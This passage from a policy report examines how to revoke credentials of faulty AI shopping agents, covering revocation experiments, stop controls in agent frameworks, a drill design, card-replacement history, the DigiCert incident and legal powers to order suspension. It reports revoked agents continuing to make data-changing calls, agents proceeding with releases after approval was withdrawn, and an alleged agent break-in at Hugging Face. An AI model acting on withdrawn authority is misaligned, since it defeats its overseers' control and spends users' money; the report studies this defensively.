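| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed message | The message may never arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The gateways may not have it |
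| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and issued a receipt | A forbidden change may still get through |
| C5 | No gateway has let a forbidden change through during a stated period | A later request, or a gateway missing from the list, may still cause one |

For a credential e and an observation period P, the revocation is complete when

Complete(e, P) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, P).

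C1 to C3 show progress but don't appear in the formula. Two revocations could have identical records up to C3, even though every gateway refuses the agent in one case, while in the other the revocation message never reaches one gateway, which lets the agent delete a file. Someone who sees only those records can't tell the two cases apart, so they can't reliably say that a revocation is complete. They also need evidence from the gateways and from the files or accounts that the agent could change.

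### A fault after the message was stored

Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 cloud servers. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers, each connected to four of the gateways. The others ran the identity server that issued the revocations, the file and database services, and the test equipment. They created the fault with a network rule that stopped one receiver from contacting its four gateways. That receiver could still accept revocations, and the agent's requests could still reach every gateway.

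Each block of the experiment had a normal phase, a faulty phase and a recovery phase, with 225 calls in each phase. In the normal phase, the gateways refused every call. In the faulty phase, the cut-off receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 calls succeeded, and each successful call wrote a file or a database row. After the researchers removed the fault, the gateways again refused every call. All 30 blocks gave the same result, as did 30 more on a second set of 16 servers.

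The researchers assigned the calls to gateways in rotation, and 112 of them went to the four gateways that the fault cut off, so this figure does not estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment shows what happens once such a fault occurs, but its 60 identical results do not show how common the fault is.

Another experiment ran a live agent on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its authority after its first call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which all went through, and 145 changed data.

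The agent made fewer calls under normal delivery, probably because refusals led it to give up, so the difference between 344 and 31 is partly due to its behaviour. In three of the 20 normal runs, it stopped before making any further call, so the gateways had nothing to refuse. The agent also completed only 4 of the 60 tasks across all conditions, so the experiment is better evidence of what a revoked agent can attempt than of what it can finish.

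The same fault could occur at a large merchant on the shopping platform if its head office acknowledged a new status list while some of its checkout servers kept using the old one. The platform should therefore ask for a receipt from every server that checks credentials, and resend the list wherever a receipt is missing. Having the merchant poll for missed messages may not help, because in the tests the issuer's system treated an acknowledged message as delivered and stopped holding it for collection.

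Collecting the receipts need not take long. Liu and colleagues' monitoring program took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways. At the same rate, storing receipts from 10,000 merchants with one server each would take about 37 seconds. If a missing receipt arrives later, the program keeps the violation on record, since a late receipt doesn't reverse a purchase.

### Work that outlives the credential

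In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang list the main forms of accepted work that can go ahead after a revocation, and a shopping agent could leave behind all of them:

| What remains | Shopping example | What stops it | When nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued job | An order for concert tickets waits its turn | The program that runs the queue checks for revocations before each job | The queue's records have a gap |
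| Scheduled trigger | A timer orders groceries every Friday | Someone disables the timer and accounts for orders it has already created | Nobody has a full list of timers |
| Reservation | A hotel holds a room until midnight | The hotel checks for revocations before it confirms the booking | The hotel doesn't report whether it has confirmed |
| Derived credential | The agent has exchanged its access token for a card token | The issuer withdraws the card token too | Nobody recorded the exchange |

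Stop controls in agent software don't reliably stop pending actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none fully provided the guarantee that its stop controls implied. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout. When a framework paused one action for a person's approval, another action in the same step could go ahead, so a refusal came too late to stop it. In more realistic test conversations, the models usually made changes one at a time, which avoided the approval problem. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

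Better frameworks can narrow the gap. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of a harness, the software that runs a model's tools. After a stop, the harness started no new tools, withdrew open approval requests and stopped helper agents. But one stop test failed once in ten runs for reasons the developers couldn't find. The harness also misleadingly reported to the model that someone had denied an approval request, when the stop had closed it. An agent restarted after a false alarm might then wrongly treat a purchase as rejected by its user.

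The safest place to check for a revocation is the service that makes the change, at the moment it makes it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with agents that fixed and released software, withdrawing approval for twelve releases after the agents had started work. A service that checked only whether the release had changed published all twelve, while one that also checked that the approval was still valid when it published blocked them all. After being blocked, the agents released the software to a test system in eleven cases, which they had separate permission to do. In an emergency, the platform would need to withdraw such fallback permissions as well.

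Telling the agent that it has lost approval is less dependable. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by three of the five models, but fewer by the other two. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up whether they still had approval. For the shoe purchase, the wallet should therefore check whether approval has been withdrawn when it releases the card token, even if it already checked when the agent began shopping.

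### A certificate with three verdicts

Zhu and Wang propose a certificate stating that a withdrawn authority can cause no further changes at a listed set of services. They call this state quiescence. On the shopping platform, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The platform records that a user's authority has ended, and from then on nobody can issue new credentials under it. It also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way between them.
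2. Each service sets up a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on the old authority.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence, what is still open, and what it has closed.
4. A checker matches every message sent between services with one final outcome, such as acceptance or refusal.
5. The checker combines the reports into a verdict.

Matching messages in step 4 catches orders in transit, which the separate reports would miss. For example, a ticket shop could report that it has no outgoing orders waiting, and its payment service could report that it has no incoming ones. If the shop then sent an order, both reports would have been true when made, but neither would include it.

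The verdict is "stopped" only if the evidence is complete and shows no open work. It is "not stopped" if the evidence shows something is still live, and "cannot tell" if evidence is missing or contradictory. A service that does not reply before a deadline counts as "cannot tell", however long the checker waits.

An opaque service, which provides no way to look up pending work, no fence, no final receipt and no reliable expiry date, can never support a "stopped" verdict. An opaque shop with a pending order looks the same from outside as one without, so any rule that declared the second stopped would also wrongly declare the first stopped. If 9,999 merchants on the platform supplied full evidence and one was opaque, the verdict for all 10,000 together would still be "cannot tell".

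The platform could leave the opaque merchant off the list, but the certificate would then not cover that merchant. A better solution is to certify the narrower claim that the agents' card tokens will get no new approvals anywhere, including at the opaque merchant. The token service provider can supply evidence for this if it has suspended the tokens. The claim wouldn't cover a card number the merchant had stored itself, but it would be true and would cover most of the money at risk.

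Some agents may still be running after a "stopped" verdict, and earlier purchases may still stand. A shared agent can continue under another user's authority, but only if it explicitly switches to that authority for the same task and with no wider powers.

The experiments in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* support the need for the fence. An action already scheduled still went through in both tests that only cancelled a task, and in a test that withdrew the authority without setting up a fence. In both tests with a fence, the service refused the action. All 17 test cases matched the expected results, but they ran on a local program with no real wallets, shops or payment networks. Persuading thousands of merchants to build fences and supply the evidence will be the harder task.

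### A revocation drill for the shopping platform

Certificate authorities already have to test their plans for mass revocations. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets common rules for certificate authorities and browsers, proposed requiring each authority to maintain a mass revocation plan and test it every year. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* describes this as a current rule, and Mozilla expects authorities to update their plans with what they learn. A template called *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan* allows the annual test to be a simulation, a discussion exercise or a trial in a controlled environment.

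A discussion exercise can reveal that nobody has the card network's emergency number, but not that a merchant's server ignores the status list. Revoking real customers' credentials would be a more realistic test. However, in *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's rules, one certificate authority objected that its contracts allowed revocation for security or compliance reasons, not for practice.

The platform can test revocation by creating 100 test agents with real credentials, a $1 limit per purchase and a model label that no customer's agent uses. It should revoke the credentials of 80 and leave 20 active as a comparison. If a merchant then refuses purchases from all 100, the cause may be an outage or an overly broad block. Merchants should agree to the drill beforehand, because repeated attempts with revoked credentials look like fraud.

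The platform should first revoke one type of credential at a time. If it suspended the card tokens and revoked the identity credentials together, it could miss a merchant that ignored the status list, because the payment would fail anyway. In a final round, it should revoke everything by the shared label, as it would in a real emergency. Before each round, the test agents should leave some work pending, including a queued order, a weekly purchase, a hotel reservation and a task given to a helper agent.

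The drill should include every wallet and card network, because there are few of them and each affects many agents. It should also include the largest merchants and a random sample of the rest. If 1% of merchants never apply the new list, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of them (0.99³⁰). With a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 5%.

A merchant may have many servers, so one attempt at each merchant isn't enough. A scripted test could repeat the attempt every ten seconds for 30 minutes, mostly with signed page requests that cost nothing. A script is better than a live model for this because a model might stop after the first refusal.

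For each merchant, the platform should record the time from the decision to revoke until the last accepted attempt. The time of the first refusal would be misleading, since a deleted Google key could fail on one request and work on the next. The platform should also record when the issuer acted and when each receipt arrived, to find where a delay began.

Suppose merchants refresh the status list every 15 minutes, at evenly spread times, and the platform publishes the new list immediately. The median delay should then be about 7.5 minutes, the 99th percentile just under 15, and the maximum no more than 15. If the drill gives 7 minutes, 15 minutes and 6 hours, the exposure window is 6 hours, even though the first two figures are about as expected. A good result from a random sample of 300 merchants gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all 10,000 were slower than the slowest one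 sampled, but it doesn't prove that all of them met the limit.

The drill fails if any merchant accepts a revoked agent after the 15-minute limit, or if pending work leads to a purchase after that time. It also fails if the revocation stops any of the 20 comparison agents. If evidence is missing for part of the test, the platform should record that part as "cannot tell", not as a pass, and repeat it.

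The platform should check the bank's records to see whether money moved, because refusals show only what merchants and networks reported. Each test purchase needs its own reference number so that the platform can match every attempt to a charge or confirm that there was none. Merchants can submit approved payments late, so the platform should keep checking for at least 30 days.

Suppose the test agents make 20 purchases before the revocation. After the limit, while their card tokens are still active, they attempt one purchase at each of the 300 merchants. The merchants report 298 refusals and two acceptances, so the bank should show 22 charges. If it shows 23, and the extra charge matches an attempt that a merchant reported as refused, a queued copy of the order may have gone through. Three revoked purchases have then succeeded, and the platform should find out how the third was charged despite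 the refusal.

The platform can keep some of the test agents for real emergencies. If it revokes them along with the faulty ones and has them keep trying to make $1 purchases, it can see which merchants still accept revoked agents and contact those merchants first.

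## Replacing credentials after a mass revocation

After a mass revocation, the platform has to restore access for legitimate agents without restoring it for faulty ones. Banks have faced a similar task after large data breaches, when they replaced millions of payment cards.

### Card replacement after Target and Home Depot

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers from customers of Target, a US retailer, which disclosed the theft on December 19. By January 29, the largest US banks had replaced 15 million cards at about $10 each, according to MPR News' *15M cards replaced over Target breach* (2014). By February 18, members of two trade associations for banks and credit unions had replaced 21.8 million cards, or 54.5% of the stolen total. CU Times (2014) put the replacement cost at $172 million for the banks and $30.6 million for the credit unions. NAFCU, a credit-union association,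 estimated that the theft cost all card issuers $480 million, including expenses other than replacement.

In a survey by NAFCU, reissuing cards took seven days on average, so the two months probably depended more on when banks chose to start than on how fast they could print cards.

Answering customers was a large part of the work of replacing cards after the Target breach. Banking Exchange's *Target payments breach costs to banks "deeply troubling"* quotes one small bank whose call centre was swamped for several weeks. Another received about as many extra calls as it had compromised cards, and each call cost as much as a replacement card. Customers whose cards were not on the list of compromised cards also asked for new ones.

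The 2014 Home Depot breach exposed 56 million card numbers, according to *Home Depot breach costs credit unions more than $57 million* (Stafford, 2014). Credit unions had issued 7.2 million of the cards, and the breach cost them $57.4 million, or $8.02 a card. Fraud accounted for $4.89 of the cost per card and reissuing for about a quarter, CU Times reported. By the end of October, less than two months after the breach became public, 80.1% of the affected credit unions had replaced all their exposed cards or planned to, according to the trade newspaper American Banker.

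The card issuers paid first and recovered only part of the money. Law360 reports that Target's settlement with them provided $20.25 million directly and $19.1 million through Mastercard's recovery programme. That is about $1 per stolen card, not counting anything the issuers received through Visa's programme. Home Depot paid more. Midpage's case summary, *Ne. Eng'rs Fed. Credit Union v. Home Depot, Inc* (2019), lists $120 million in card-network assessments, $14.5 million in premiums to banks that gave up their claims, and a later settlement of up to $27.25 million. The total is about $2.90 per exposed card, roughly a third of what the breach cost credit unions per card. An agent platform's contracts should state who pays for replacements and extra calls if its agents cause the revocation.

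### Why many card issuers waited

Before Target's data breach, most card issuers left exposed cards active and watched them for fraud. In a study of 71 institutions reported by SecurityWeek, a security news site, 29% said they usually reissued every exposed card after a breach, but 84% did so after Target's. Even then, many hesitated at first. American Banker's *Should Banks Issue New Cards in Wake of Target's Data Breach?* explains that replacement was expensive, customers needed their cards during the busiest shopping season, and large banks could tighten their fraud filters instead.

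Graves, Acquisti and Christin (2014), in *Should Payment Card Issuers Reissue Cards in Response to a Data Breach?*, set out the choice for credit cards as a formula. Let c be the cost of replacing a card, ρ the chance that a thief will use the old one, and f the loss if that happens. Replacing the card is cheaper when

c < ρ × f.

Researchers estimated that replacing a card cost $3 to $25 and concluded that waiting to replace it until someone attempted fraud seemed cheaper overall. They also warned that the data linking breaches to fraud were poor.

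The American Bankers Association's survey after the Target breach provides figures for the formula. Replacing a credit card cost $8.11 on average, and CFO, a finance magazine, gives the average loss as $530 per credit card. If that average covers only cards that thieves used, replacing cards saves money when ρ is above about 1.5%. The threshold falls to about 0.6% for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which spent only $2.99 per card, and rises to 2.4% for banks with less than $1 billion, which spent $12.75.

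Waiting makes less sense when the agents themselves are faulty, because a fault in a model can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas thieves never use many of the card numbers they steal. Card issuers usually send a new card before cancelling the old one, so the customer always has a card. A platform can do the same if its agents' credentials have been exposed but not yet misused. If an agent is already buying the wrong things, the platform has to disable the old credentials before activating the new ones.

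### How stored card details survive a replacement

A new card number doesn't necessarily cut off the shops that stored the old one. With an account updater, the change typically reaches them like this:

1. The bank replaces the card and sends the old and new numbers to the card network.
2. A shop that has stored the card asks the network, usually through its own bank or payment processor, whether anything has changed.
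3. The network returns the new number, and the shop uses it for the next charge.

If the shop stored a card token, the token service provider can remap that token, which means linking it to the new card number in the provider's vault. The shop keeps sending the same token, and the charge goes to the new card.

Both services reduce the number of times customers must enter new card details. If each of the invented platform's 100,000 users had five subscriptions on the affected card, they would have to enter new details 500,000 times in total without these services.

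They can also undo a cut-off. Suppose the shoe buyer's bank replaces her card because her agent has misbehaved. If the agent's card token is still active and the provider remaps it along with her others, the agent can charge the new card. The 300 subscription charges an hour across the platform in the earlier example could also move to the new cards.

The bank should delete the agent's card token before replacing the card, then check that the token fails. If the bank has only suspended the token, it should test that remapping the token to the new card leaves the suspension in place. The platform can supply a list of subscriptions its agents started, so that users can cancel the ones they don't want. Excluding the whole card from the account updater would be simpler, but payments the user wants, such as insurance, might then fail too.

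### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 website certificates because of a missing underscore. Customers can prove they control a domain by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public address records. In some cases, the value needed an underscore in front so that it could never match a real domain name, and DigiCert had left it out. DigiCert (2024) called the odds of a match "practically negligible", but industry rules still required revocation within 24 hours.

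According to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, DigiCert filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on July 29 but took until 22:36 to identify the certificates and notify customers. There were 6,807 affected customers, according to an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council. Some customers thought the notification email was phishing, and others said they never received it.

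One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites where people manage their health benefits. On July 30 it asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a court can grant without hearing the other side. The court granted it about an hour later, before DigiCert could respond. The order barred DigiCert, for seven days or until a hearing, from revoking the certificates of 72 Alegeus websites. Alegeus had argued that revocation would block access to healthcare accounts and that DigiCert was at fault, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025).

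DigiCert received the order at 19:01 and decided 51 minutes later to allow delays until August 3. Another reason was the risk to critical infrastructure, which DigiCert had already discussed with browser makers. It meant to allow delays only in exceptional cases, but about 500 requests arrived and its staff couldn't sort them in time. It then postponed every revocation unless the customer had confirmed a replacement.

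DigiCert revoked none of the certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert says it finished revoking them at about 19:30 on August 3, nearly 117 hours after notifying customers. On August 2, DigiCert and Alegeus had jointly asked the court to lift the order, and the court did so the next day.

DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who replaced certificates by hand. heise online's *DigiCert*, a German news report, describes a telecoms company that ordered extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates. Automation helped less than it should have, because some customers' software needed a person's approval or could not detect that it should renew early. DigiCert has since added a signal for when such software should renew. An agent platform could use a similar signal to replace access tokens and identity keys without involving users.

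The platform also needs an up-to-date list of which agents hold which credentials. DigiCert took about 20 hours on July 29 to go from its first report to notifying customers. It later set a six-hour target for producing such lists and began monthly unannounced tests.

Platforms need to set rules for exceptions before an emergency. In the thread that Rowley opened, DigiCert concluded that any hint of a possible delay brings a flood of requests. A platform could name the few services that qualify, such as medicine orders, and prepare a restricted credential for them. It should also have the contract terms that allow suspension ready to send to a court within minutes. According to the CA/Browser Forum presentation, the Utah court did not receive all the contract documents.

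One commenter in the thread argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline, but it could have shut down healthcare websites over a defect that nobody was known to have exploited. For agents that are spending money wrongly, revoking before notifying is the right order, provided the platform starts with suspension.

### Approving agents again

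Agents' credentials don't have to be printed or posted, so software can issue 100,000 new access tokens in minutes. Replacing physical cards for the same number of users would cost $1 million at $10 each. The user's steps take longer, because she may have to reconnect the wallet, add her card again and sign a new mandate.

Users might not return to their shopping agents as readily as cardholders returned to their debit cards after the Target breach. Boston Fed (2016) found that consumers' security ratings for debit cards were 11.3% lower shortly after the breach, but found no significant change in debit card use from 2013 to 2014. Cardholders only had to activate a card that came in the mail, while users who have just read that shopping agents went wrong have to decide whether to trust theirs again.

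Criminals can exploit the rush to replace credentials by sending messages such as "Your agent is paused, tap here to approve it." The link could lead to a fake page, or to an approval for the criminals' own agent. If 1% of the 100,000 users were fooled (an invented rate), the criminals would control 1,000 mandates worth up to $200,000 a day. But warning users to ignore all such messages would make them miss real ones. DigiCert's customers mistook a real notice for phishing.

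The platform can announce the problem in an email without links and ask users to open its app themselves. A passkey works only with the genuine website or app, so a fake page can't use it. But it doesn't protect a user who approves the wrong agent on the genuine site. So during the restoration, the approval screen should offer only agents the user had before the revocation, with the same or lower spending limits. Users can add new agents a few days later.

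### Resuming or reissuing

Suppose the platform suspends all 100,000 agents for one day. It can resume their card tokens at 100 commands a second, which takes 17 minutes. If all the mandates last 30 days and their end dates are spread evenly, about 3,300 expire during the suspension, and only those users have to approve again.

If the platform deletes the card tokens and revokes the other credentials instead, every user has to approve again. Let N be the number of users, s the share who ever return, and a the share of the returning users still waiting who approve each day. The number of agents restored after t days is

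R(t) = N × s × (1 − (1 − a)ᵗ).

The table assumes that 90% of users return. It uses two invented approval rates, 30% a day (fast) and 10% a day (slow), and leaves out time for testing.

| Time after the decision to restore | Suspended, then resumed | Deleted, fast approval | Deleted, slow approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97,000 to 97,600 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| 7 days | 98,200 to 99,400 | 82,600 | 47,000 |
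| 30 days | 99,500 to 99,700 | 90,000 | 86,200 |

After deletion, recovery takes the platform weeks even at the fast rate, and a tenth of its users never return. Deletion also creates 100,000 opportunities for impersonation instead of about 3,300.

Resuming suspended credentials is safe only if nobody else has them, because a thief who has copied an agent's private key would regain access too. The platform can combine the two methods by suspending everything, finding out which credentials leaked, then deleting those and resuming the rest. If 5% leaked, about 95,000 users avoid a full reissue.

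Orders queued during a suspension may all go through at once when it ends. An agent could buy concert tickets that the user has since bought herself. The platform should cancel queued orders before it lifts the suspension and have each agent check whether the user's conditions still hold.

### The order of restoration

Essential services should return first, but only on a version without the fault. If no such version is available, users can place essential orders themselves with their own cards.

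| Step | Agents to restore | Tests before restoring them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents that buy medicine or pay for insurance and phone lines, limited to named merchants | Verifiers still refuse the faulty version; these agents run on another one; their credentials have not leaked |
| 2 | Other agents on versions verified as safe | The agents from step 1 have shown no fault; queued orders are gone |
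| 3 | Agents on the repaired version | The repaired version passes the cases that exposed the fault, using test accounts |
| 4 | Agents whose credentials leaked | The old copies fail everywhere; the user has approved the agent's new key |

In steps 2 and 3, the platform should begin with a random batch of 300 agents. If none of them are faulty, the platform can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group are, as with the sample of merchants in the revocation drill. A temporary cap of $20 a day per agent limits the batch's spending to $6,000 a day, compared with $60,000 under the usual cap.

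Each batch after the first can be ten times larger than the one before. If all 100,000 agents belonged to one group, batches of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 would leave 66,700 for the fourth. With a day of observation after each batch, the last agents would return on the fourth day, so testing takes far longer than the 17 minutes that the resume commands take. After a deletion, testing limits how quickly agents return for the first two days, and then the platform has to wait for users to approve.

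Observing a batch for one day is enough only if the fault would appear within a day. If the fault affected weekly grocery orders, each batch has to run for at least a week before the next one starts. If any agent repeats the fault, the platform should suspend its whole group again and leave the other groups running.

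## Giving authorities a lawful power to order revocation

If the invented platform can't or won't suspend its faulty agents, someone else must order the suspension and needs the legal right to do so. A wallet or card network can act under its contracts, a regulator can use its existing powers, and a government can invoke emergency law.

| | Contract or network rules | Regulator's existing powers | Emergency law |
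|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The platform, wallet, card issuer or card network | The authority that supervises the firm | A president or cabinet |
| What it can cover | Credentials the company issues or accepts | The supervised firm's conduct | Property and services of a whole class of people |
| Standard | The contract, within limits set by payment law | The grounds in the regulator's statute | An emergency as the statute defines it |
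| Speed | Seconds to hours | Hours to months | One day in Canada in 2022, once the government had declared an emergency |
| Who pays for a mistake | The company, unless the contract limits its liability | Often nobody, because the firm or regulator may be immune | Often nobody, for the same reason |

### Companies acting under contract

Companies can usually act fastest. In the EU, Article 68 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) lets the issuer of a payment instrument, such as a card, reserve the right to block it for objectively justified reasons. These must relate to the instrument's security, suspected unauthorised or fraudulent use, or, for credit, a much higher risk that the customer can't repay. The issuer must tell the customer before the block if possible, or immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. Once the reasons no longer apply,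 it must unblock or replace the instrument. UK law has nearly the same rule.

If a thief has stolen the platform's keys, the card issuer clearly has grounds to block the agents' card tokens. The grounds are weaker if a model update makes agents buy shoes in the wrong size, because nobody has committed fraud and the card is secure. The issuer can't simply add a new ground to its contract, since PSD2 generally forbids terms that leave customers worse off than its rules do. But if the platform isn't a payment provider, PSD2's Article 68 doesn't bind it, so its terms of service can include a right to suspend any agent that behaves unexpectedly.

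A new Payment Services Regulation will replace PSD2. The Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026, and the European Parliament still had to adopt the text when Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) appeared on November 19. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to PwC Legal, so Article 68 will probably govern these blocks until at least autumn 2028. The Commission's 2023 proposal kept a similar blocking rule. The regulation will also require payment firms to share information when they have objectively justified grounds to suspect fraud, which could help them spot a hijacked platform sooner.

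The US has no close equivalent of Article 68. Regulation E doesn't empower an official to order a block. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, makes a bank liable for damage it causes by failing to make a transfer that the customer properly requested under the account's terms. A bank that plans to refuse agents' payments in an emergency therefore needs account terms that allow this.

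A contract can also set the damages for a mistake in advance, as Blycha and colleagues suggest. They also suggest narrowing an agent's powers instead of revoking them where a full stop would cause significant loss. On the platform, agents make up to 200,000 purchases a day, each for $100. If a card network promised users $1 for each purchase it wrongly delayed, a mistaken three-day suspension would cost it at most $600,000.

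### Regulators and the firms they supervise

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can ask a model's provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These powers don't let the Commission suspend a card token or cancel a user's mandate. If the fault is in an agent platform's own software, withdrawing the model might achieve little, because the platform could switch its agents to another model and keep the same credentials.

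The UK has a more direct power. Under the Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England can direct the operator of a recognised payment system, such as Visa Europe, to take or stop a specified action. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to UK financial stability, the operator is immune from damages for following it. The Bank could in principle tell Visa to refuse the platform's requestor ID. But losses of $20 million a day wouldn't threaten the financial system, so the Bank might lack grounds to act, and Visa would probably lack immunity if it complied.

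US banking regulators can issue temporary orders that take effect as soon as a bank receives them. The legal test concerns harm to the bank and its depositors, so a wave of unwanted shoe purchases would rarely meet it. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could instead ask a federal court to halt the platform's agents temporarily. Courts can move quickly, as the DigiCert restraining order showed, but authorities often sue long after the harm. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

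A regulator without a clear power to order revocation might ask the card networks to revoke payment tokens voluntarily. The US Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, because of its political views. The Court unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

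Officials may still try to persuade companies. To tell persuasion from a threat, the Court considered the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. The ruling concerns attempts to punish or suppress speech, so it matters more for agents that collect political donations than for agents that buy the wrong product. It also doesn't guarantee compensation, since an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

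### Emergency powers and domestic faults

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president block property and transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The property must involve a foreign interest. A faulty update by a US platform wouldn't qualify. If foreign hackers took over the platform, the president could probably block their property, but the act is a poor basis for suspending card tokens that belong to 100,000 US users. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The case concerned imports, but it suggests that the Court won't read wide powers into the act merely because a president has declared an emergency.

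British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage, for example by disrupting the supply of money. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. The Treasury has a separate power to freeze assets during a threat to the economy, but only against overseas governments and residents. In the EU, emergency powers mostly belong to the member states.

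It is unclear whether any law or order adopted in 2026 explicitly lets an authority revoke agent credentials. US Executive Order 14409 mentions AI agents, and Blycha and colleagues describe it as directing enforcement against people who use agents to access data unlawfully. Prosecuting them may deter misuse, but it doesn't revoke a credential during an emergency.

### Canada's account freezes

Canada used emergency financial powers in February 2022. For about three weeks, protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, filled downtown Ottawa, and trucks blocked important border crossings. The government invoked the Emergencies Act on February 14, for the first time since the law was created in 1988, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026).

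The freezes followed a day later under the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022):

1. The order applied to any "designated person", meaning anyone directly or indirectly engaged in a prohibited activity. It listed no names.
2. Banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment firms had to check continually whether they held such a person's property.
3. They had to stop dealing with that property and stop providing the person with financial services.
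4. They had to report the property and related transactions to the police or the intelligence service.
5. Nobody could bring civil proceedings against them for complying.

The payment firms included any that started, authorised, cleared or settled electronic transfers. Similar wording today would probably cover a wallet that serves shopping agents. The group of people affected was also wide, because the measures were meant to include those who financially supported the illegal activities, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures*. The finance minister said banks could freeze an account immediately, without a court order, as reported by The Logic, a business news site.

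The order worked quickly. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Isabelle Jacques of Canada's finance department said financial firms had frozen about 280 products, such as bank accounts and credit cards, holding about C$8 million. The firms had relied largely on information from the police. They began lifting the freezes on February 21 and finished by February 24, nine days after the order took effect.

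The freezes worked less well for people caught by mistake. Paul Rouleau, who led the mandatory public inquiry, called them appropriate but said people who had complied needed a clearer way to get their accounts back, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. He also thought it unjust to freeze someone's account because a spouse had joined the protest. One protester, Evan Blackman, was locked out of all his accounts hours after his release from custody. Western Standard's *Ottawa man appeals after bank accounts frozen under Emergencies Act* reports that he is appealing his conviction and arguing that the freezes violated his rights.

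Whether the government could lawfully use the act is still in dispute. The inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but Federal Court judge Richard Mosley disagreed in January 2024. He also found that freezing the accounts was a "seizure" under Canada's constitution, and that the freezes and the reporting to the police were together unreasonable (JURIST, 2024).

The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his decision on January 16, 2026. In its summary, the court attributes the search-and-seizure violation to the order's reporting duties, which required banks to disclose customers' property without a warrant or specific procedures. The court called the implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". A revocation order for agents can avoid much of this problem by requiring card networks to suspend card tokens but not to report the users.

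The appeal court also found too little evidence of an emergency. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by the legal scholar Paul Daly, explains why. Daly had assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, but he quotes the judgment at length. The court held that economic disruption didn't amount to the "serious violence" the act required. Canada's intelligence service had advised that there was no threat to national security, and officials never completed the second assessment one of them had requested.

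On that reading, Canada couldn't use the same power against shopping agents that wasted money, even if they wasted $20 million a day. The act also requires that no other Canadian law can deal effectively with the emergency. That would be hard to show if the card networks could already block the agents under their own rules.

The law may still change. On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) docket showed that the court would hear the government's appeal but had not set a hearing date, and that the schedule for written arguments ran to May 2027. The government argues that the lower courts judged the emergency with hindsight instead of asking whether officials had acted reasonably on what they knew, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026).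 Court review has already taken more than four years, although the freezes lasted nine days at most.

### A 72-hour suspension under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

If a US authority orders the suspension, it has to respect due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before or after the government takes away a person's liberty or property. A card network that acts on its own generally doesn't have this duty. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits without first holding a hearing, partly because he could have a full one later. It weighed three factors:

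- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Suppose a statute lets a federal agency order card networks to suspend all 100,000 agents for 72 hours. The agency estimates from the evidence that there is an 80% chance of a fault and that, if there is one, a tenth of the agents have it. These figures and the medicine figures below are invented.

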